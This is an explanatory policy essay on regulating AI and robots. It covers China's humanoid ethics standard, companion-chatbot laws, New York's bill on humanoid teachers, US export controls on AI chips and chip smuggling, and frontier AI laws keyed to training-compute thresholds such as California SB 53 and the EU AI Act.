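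On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

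### China's planned ethics standard for humanoids

The physical harm weapons cause is easy to recognise. Emotional harm is harder to define, and China has chosen to address it by targeting the machine's body. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics, and opened the plans for comment from 3 to 9 December. The ministry has published a plan for the ethics standard but not yet the detailed text. The final wording matters because companies in China may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard.

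The plan concentrates on humanoids that work close to people in homes, elderly care, childcare and public services. According to a Xinhua report in Legal Daily's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the robots would have to remind users throughout that they are robots, and could not lead users into emotional dependence. The planned duties differ in how much they have to do with a body:

| Planned duty | Would a chatbot raise the same problem? |
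|---|---|
| Constant reminder that this is a robot | Yes, and more acutely |
| No encouragement of emotional dependence | Yes |
| One-click switch to turn off the emotional mode | Yes |
| User's confirmation before intimate contact | No |
| Automatic privacy protection in private settings | Partly, but a chatbot cannot follow someone into the bathroom |
| Unique, tamper-proof identity code | Partly, but the code identifies a particular machine |

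The constant reminder fits robots least well. A person typing to a chatbot may not know whether a human is answering, but few people will mistake a metal humanoid for a person. The reminder would be more useful on robots with lifelike skin. It could even mislead users, because some robots hand control to a remote worker when they get stuck, and the user might then want to know that a person is watching.

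The rule on intimate contact makes sense only for machines with bodies, and it will be difficult to write. A care-home robot that washes a resident touches her intimately every day. The robot will be useless if she has to confirm each movement, but a single confirmation that lasts for months protects her very little. A resident with dementia may not be able to confirm anything.

The identity code has a clearer purpose, since investigators could use it after an incident to trace a robot to whoever is responsible, much as Remote ID is supposed to connect a drone with its owner. The plan would also require somebody to permanently destroy a robot's stored data at the end of its life.

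Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. These companies know what is technically possible, but they would also benefit from a standard that their own robots already meet.

The ministry wants a separate standard because existing ones overlook humanlike interaction and simulated emotion, which are both features of the software. A company selling an emotionally demanding companion could put the same program into a furry animal or a talking lamp. The standard would not cover those products, or Balkin's robotic cat, unless the drafters define "humanoid" very loosely.

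### Rules on companion software

Laws on companion chatbots address the same harm without mentioning a body. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

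This definition would probably also cover the software in a companion robot, whether the robot looked like a woman, a cat or a lamp. It excludes customer-service bots and those voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. These exclusions depend on what the product does for the user, so a company cannot avoid the definition by changing the casing.

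China has also taken this approach. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave an emotional companionship service. This is similar to the off switch in the humanoid plan. A Chinese company that sells a talking humanoid could therefore face similar duties for both the conversation and the machine.

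Two or three hours of use is a rough proxy for unhealthy attachment. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes every night may depend on it more than a teenager who plays with one for an afternoon. But companies can measure hours, and there is not yet an agreed measure of emotional dependence that the humanoid standard could use instead.

### Whether a body strengthens attachment

A separate rule for robots would be easier to defend if people responded more strongly to a machine in the room than to the same program on a screen, and there is decent evidence that they do. *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experimental studies that compared robots with on-screen versions. People generally found a robot more persuasive, and viewed it more positively, when it was physically present.

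Li also found that people did not respond differently to a robot on video and an animated character on a screen, so presence seems to matter more than having a robot's body. This supports rules for machines that share a room with people, but it gives no particular reason to single out humanoids, since a robotic cat is just as present.

A study of dieters comes closer to measuring attachment over time. In *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) gave each of 45 people a small robot coach, a computer running similar software or a paper log to record what they ate. The robot had a head and eyes but no arms or legs. People used the robot for about 51 days on average, compared with 36 for the computer and 27 for the paper log. Robot users also reported a closer relationship with their coach than computer users did with theirs.

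These findings call for some caution because the robots were far less fluent than today's language models. A chatbot that remembers a user's whole life may now create a stronger bond than a clumsy machine with a few stock phrases. The studies also measured persuasion, liking and persistence, not the harmful dependence that concerns the Chinese ministry. Sticking to a diet is a benefit, although a machine that can keep someone on a diet for longer could presumably also keep her talking for longer. On this evidence, a body is a reason for extra care with companion robots, but the software still needs rules too.

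### New York's bill on humanoid teachers

The Salamanca school district in western New York planned to bring a humanoid robot called Sally into a high school classroom in autumn 2026. Sally, made by Realbotix, has silicone skin, long hair, facial expressions and a moving upper body, and comes with an AI avatar that students would use for personalised help. The state education commissioner wrote to the district with concerns about how a humanoid would affect a classroom, and the district put the project on hold.

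State senators then introduced a bill aimed at such robots. It would require school districts and charter schools to adopt policies barring AI-enabled humanoids from classroom instruction, one-to-one teaching, tutoring and grading, according to Humanoid.guide's *New York bill would ban AI humanoid school robots from teaching*. The same robots could still greet visitors or carry books.

Whether the classroom bill applies depends almost entirely on the machine's body, because teaching is lawful and so is teaching with software. Salamanca could keep its robot, Sally, in storage and let students use the avatar on their laptops without violating the bill. Its sponsor, Shelley Mayer, mainly argues that education depends on human interaction, but an avatar lacks that as much as a robot does. The ban on grading is even harder to explain, because the same model would give an essay the same mark whether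 or not the model had a face.

The bill makes more sense as a rule about social roles. A humanoid at the front of the room takes the teacher's place in a way that a program on a laptop does not, and students may treat it as a teacher. Research on physical presence makes this plausible, but it also suggests that a body could help students learn. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues (2012) divided 100 people into five groups to solve logic puzzles. Those who got personalised advice from a robot in the room improved their times on repeated puzzles more than those who got it from a video of the robot or from its voice alone. The study did not test learning over a school year, and it did not look at children's emotional development, which is what another sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, is worried about.

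Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, said a statewide ban was premature before anyone had run a pilot. That is a fair point about evidence, but the sponsors also want to prevent pilots with real pupils. A compromise would permit small trials with parents' consent and an independent evaluation, but the bill as described does not provide for them.

New York's legislature has also passed a bill by Gonzalez that would restrict chatbots with certain unsafe features from interacting with minors. It was awaiting the governor's decision when the humanoid bill appeared. Gonzalez said the chatbot bill would have required Salamanca to ensure that the avatar did not encourage emotional attachment. The chatbot bill addresses that harm better than the humanoid bill does, because it would apply to the software whether it runs on a robot or a laptop. The humanoid bill will have to be reintroduced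 in January 2027, when a new legislative term begins.

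## Export controls on AI chips

The care robot, the classroom avatar and the companion chatbot may all depend on models that run in distant data centres, on chips that only a few companies can design. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its measured performance.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rules, explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. Older controls on weapons-related business generally applied only if an exporter knew what the buyer intended, and China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made that harder to find out. A chip's speed is much easier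 to find out, and the Bureau used the highest figure in the manufacturer's brochure.

### Two limits in 2022

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing speed.** The number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. For example, 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers would do.
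- **Bandwidth.** The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory.

Exporters needed a licence to send such a chip to China, and the Bureau would normally refuse one.

The bandwidth limit was a proxy for use in a large cluster. Developers train a big model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. Gaming chips can be very fast but have poor connections to one another, so the bandwidth limit also kept the rule from covering gamers' computers. But it gave Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, a way round the rule. Nvidia's published specifications show how:

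| Chip | Speed score (limit 4,800) | Bandwidth (limit 600 GB/s) | Covered in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800 was legal to sell even though it was more than three times as fast as the limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the Bureau changed the rule, and calls both chips "barely downgraded".

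The lower bandwidth slowed training, but engineers could avoid part of the delay by having the chips calculate while they waited for data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025.

### The formulas of 2023

The Bureau closed this gap in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responded to 43 public comments, some of which complained that only a handful of specialists could understand the original rule. The revision replaced the old speed score with total processing performance (TPP):

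TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. For ordinary AI chips, TPP equals the old score.

The Bureau also dropped the bandwidth limit and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only parts of the chip made with advanced transistors count.) A chip now had to exceed just one of the two main limits, as National Law Review explains. Export Compliance Daily sets out a lower tier for less powerful chips. Together, the thresholds for data-centre chips were:

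| TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The A800 performs 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its area is 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. It narrowly exceeds both main limits. The Bureau seems to have set the limits with the A100 in mind, since the A800 is the same chip with slower connections.

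Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes the density limit as a response to a workaround in which a manufacturer divides a powerful chip into several weak ones. If Nvidia cut the A800 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the same density of 6.04, so the rule would still cover all three. Cutting it into four would bring each chip below 1,600 and outside the rule, but the buyer would need four times as many chips and would have to connect them.

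The rule exempted most gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China that scored about 4,700. The Bureau was not mainly concerned about Chinese gamers, but AI developers can use gaming cards too.

### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the notification tier began. It was built on the same 814-square-millimetre chip as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density was only 2.9. With the same performance, a 600-square-millimetre chip would have had a density of 3.9 and exporters would have had to notify the Bureau, so the rule gave Nvidia a reason to use more silicon than it needed.

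Nvidia gave up a good deal in the H20 to keep it below the limit, as DJI did with its 249-gram drone. The chip had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200, which Nvidia was selling elsewhere, so it was much worse for training. But according to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model to answer users).

A language model generates text one short piece, called a token, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. With a 70-gigabyte model, the H20 could generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user, and the H100 up to 48.

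Neither formula measured memory speed. This omission mattered more as developers began building reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration reversed the policy three months later. China then restricted H20 imports.

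On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but the Bureau now decides case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The conditions include:

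- Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers.
- Exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

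The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and its closest AMD competitor, the MI325X, about 20,900. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently set its new limit just above a product it wanted to permit, at more than four times the 2023 limit. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, defended the change in a Bureau press release, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

Sales started slowly. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside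 mainland China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. By November about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

### Smuggling

Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to comply with export controls, but smugglers also send banned chips to China, usually by ordering them through a company in another country. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there is no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, while the A800 and H800 were still legal. Industry sources told Allen that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. Some smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers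 of servers already in China onto other machines.

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated smuggling in two ways. The first method added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. This total was discounted for doubtful allegations, then scaled up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second method estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each handled.

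The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which could plausibly range from 10 to 80 percent.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this range. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. These figures are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work.

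Trade statistics provide a separate way to estimate chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia disagrees that smuggling matters much, calling it "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

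### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent a restricted chip in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The export rules cover the movement of chips, and a rented chip stays in the data centre.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows how renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them.

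ChinaTalk added up the computing power available to China from every source:

| Source | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

About 400,000 of the legal imports were chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to comply with the controls. Renting appears to be more than twice as important a source of computing as either redesigned or smuggled chips, but is the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk estimated it with a simulation based on reports of particular data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowed for undiscovered ones. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing serves Chinese firms.

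ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic in doubting that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large-scale training. It cites the delay in sending data over long distances, but a developer can run the whole training job inside one foreign data centre, where the distance to Beijing hardly matters.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries. It would have placed few limits on the United States and 18 close allies, and kept the existing restrictions on China and other adversaries. One aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through places like Malaysia.

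Large cloud companies could exceed a country's cap if the US government approved them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that an approved company had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced computing in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. A company with a million chips could therefore have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

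The rule would also have controlled model weights, or parameters. A company that obtains the weights can run the model without paying for the training, so limits on chips alone would leave a gap. The control would have covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a compute threshold like those in later state laws on frontier models. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

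Export controls cannot reach open weights anyway, but the exemption meant a developer would need a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it, so there is no evidence on how well the caps or the weight control would have worked.

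### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have some way to show whether smugglers have diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and electronic location checks among the options.

In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. A chip in Shanghai therefore could not pass for one in Kuala Lumpur unless the smuggler could copy the chip's digital signature.

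The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the main requirement.

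Location checks would do little about renting, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote use. ChinaTalk also recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. That would make the controls depend partly on who uses a chip, and the government would have to monitor thousands of customers instead of a few chip designers.

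### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models, which many critics take as evidence that the controls failed. DeepSeek's success with 2,048 H800s suggests that clever engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, and the shortage may have encouraged such engineering. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken much of that market.

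Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek had plenty of chips when it needed them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built up a stock of chips that only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, could match. The H800s that trained V3 were legal because their bandwidth was below the limit in the Bureau's 2022 rule. On this reading, V3 is evidence that the Bureau drafted the rule badly, much as supporters of assault weapons bans blame the wording of the 1994 law.

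Chinese developers also seem to want more chips than they can get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers probably wouldn't pay if Chinese chips were as good. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that China's own supply was split among many developers and tended to have a high defect rate.

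The controls may matter more as developers need more computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites predictions that a frontier model could need millions by 2030. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. A country with that share can still train one excellent model, but training many, or serving them to hundreds of millions of people, will be harder.

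The evidence for scarcity is fairly strong, but it does not show how far ahead Chinese models would be without the controls. The evidence on military uses is weaker. A weapons laboratory might need only a few thousand chips, and even the lowest estimates of smuggling exceed that.

### How chip controls differ from gun bans

Nvidia and AMD design nearly all the advanced AI chips that China has legally imported, so American officials could stop H20 sales by contacting one company. By contrast, more than 40 gunmakers sold altered versions of assault weapons after 1994. Chips are harder to control once they reach server makers, cloud companies and dealers.

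The limits on chips also more directly restrict what makes the product useful. Colt could remove a bayonet mount without making its rifle less deadly, but Nvidia had to cut about 85 percent of its best chip's arithmetic performance to sell the H20. The A800 was the exception because Nvidia could reduce its bandwidth without reducing its arithmetic performance.

Exemptions for old stock also matter less for chips than for guns. An ammunition magazine from 1993 still works as well as it did then, while an A100 is already far slower than the best new chips. Stockpiling can still help a developer for a few years, so the Bureau rejected calls for a long delay before the 2022 rule took effect, arguing that six months would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. American gunmakers had done much the same while Congress debated the 1994 ban.

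Chip controls differ from the federal gun ban most in how quickly the government can change them. The Bureau closed the A800 gap in about a year, while Congress left the flaws in the gun ban unrepaired for ten. The Bureau can issue a final rule without seeking public comment first. The limits need regular updating because a fixed number covers more products as chips improve. CNAS (2023) warned that this wider coverage would also give smugglers more restricted chips to divert.

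The same freedom let the government restrict the H20 and then allow it within three months, and later approve a chip more than six times as fast as the H20. Congress is now considering whether to limit this discretion. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let lawmakers review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as they can with arms sales. In July, legislators moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip bills for the defence package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

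## Frontier AI laws based on training compute

Export controls limit how much computing power a Chinese developer can buy. Several laws on AI models instead treat computing power as a sign that a model may be dangerous. They apply once a model's training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, exceeds a set number called a compute threshold.

These laws address much larger harms than a fall in a care home. California's current law addresses the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but the amount of compute can't be used to determine whether a particular model could contribute to such harm.

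### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. *Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives the formula in its account of a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a language model's prediction errors fall steadily as compute, parameters and data increase.

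Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a quarter of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A model trained on the same text would need more than 830 billion parameters to exceed California's threshold.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward a model's training compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

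A second method starts from the chips. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 A100s would take about 13 weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so an outsider could in principle check the training compute a developer reports without seeing the model. Governments have instead relied on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical way to verify these reports or detect undisclosed training runs.

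### The thresholds since 2023

President Biden set the first of these thresholds in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold but under the one in President Biden's executive order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how state legislators in the United States then mostly followed Biden's order.

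| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
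| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The European threshold is flexible. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to persuade the European Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The American state laws have no such procedures, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside them.

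The Commission also uses a much lower number, 10²³, in its guidance on whether a model is general-purpose. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that listed training compute among several criteria for identifying "critical AI".

### What a developer has to do above the threshold

Biden's order mainly required companies to give the government information. They had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against hackers.

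California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. According to National Law Review, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. Developers with large revenues must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of their risk assessments. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and Illinois laws with California's because all three depend on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

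None of these laws prohibits training a model above the threshold or requires a permit for it. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds 10²⁶ operations must complete paperwork and testing, whereas a harmless foreign robot that meets the FCC's definition cannot go on sale in the United States without an exemption.

### What counts toward the total

Training has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer may then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

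The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes SB 53's definition, which counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A preamble to the EU's AI Act takes the same approach and also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

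Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance was about pretraining, and that later stages usually added only about 1 percent to the total. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a total that included fine-tuning would need constant recalculation.

Their second point is much weaker now. Developers of reasoning models use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, and xAI indicated in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had used about as much for that stage as for pretraining. If the 200-billion-parameter model above generated five trillion tokens of practice answers and trained on all of them, it would need about eight operations per parameter per token, two to generate and six to train. This would add 8 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to 3.2 × 10²⁵, so a law that counted only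 pretraining would leave out a quarter of the compute.

Counting all the compute behind a model could have created a different problem by covering companies that did little of the training. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and spends a few thousand dollars adapting it for care homes. The adapted model has more than 10²⁶ operations behind it, but the start-up performed hardly any of them. SB 53 avoids this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves. The vetoed SB 1047 had a separate test for adapted models. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, fine-tuning would have created a newly covered model only if it exceeded a separate compute threshold and cost more than $10 million.

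Distillation is the hardest case. A developer has a large "teacher" model generate answers and trains a smaller "student" on them, which gives the student much of the teacher's ability. Generating a trillion tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10²³ operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, including those, would take another 1.8 × 10²⁴. Even if the law counted both, the total would be about a fifth of the EU's threshold.

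The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, no matter how few operations it took. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to SB 53.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the thresholds in existing laws and found that none of them counts the compute a model uses after training, when it answers questions. A developer can often make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without more training, and this doesn't change the model's legal status.

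### Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have burdened developers much more than the laws that followed it. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly audits, and a way to shut the model down completely, and the attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. CSIS notes that the bill would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

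Laws based on training compute do leave a gap for small models. That is a reason to add provisions for small models, but hardly a reason to leave large ones without rules. One way to do this is to set a lower threshold, as Biden's order did, for the field where a small model might do the most damage.

The objection about deployment is the general argument for rules on use, and it is persuasive for ordinary harms. But SB 1047 addressed catastrophes, for which the intended setting matters much less. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask a model sold for drafting emails, and a thief who steals a model's parameters can use them for anything.

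Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which is open to both objections because it has the same 10²⁶ threshold and applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition, partly by excluding models below the threshold and dropping independent audits. In the final law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. The two bills differ far more in the burdens they impose than in the models they target, so the burdens probably mattered more to the outcome than the veto message suggests.

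### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe compute as a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They defend it only as an initial filter. High training compute should lead a regulator to examine the model and require tests, and the results should determine which precautions the developer must take. Airport metal detectors work similarly, since an alarm leads to a search, which usually finds something harmless such as keys.

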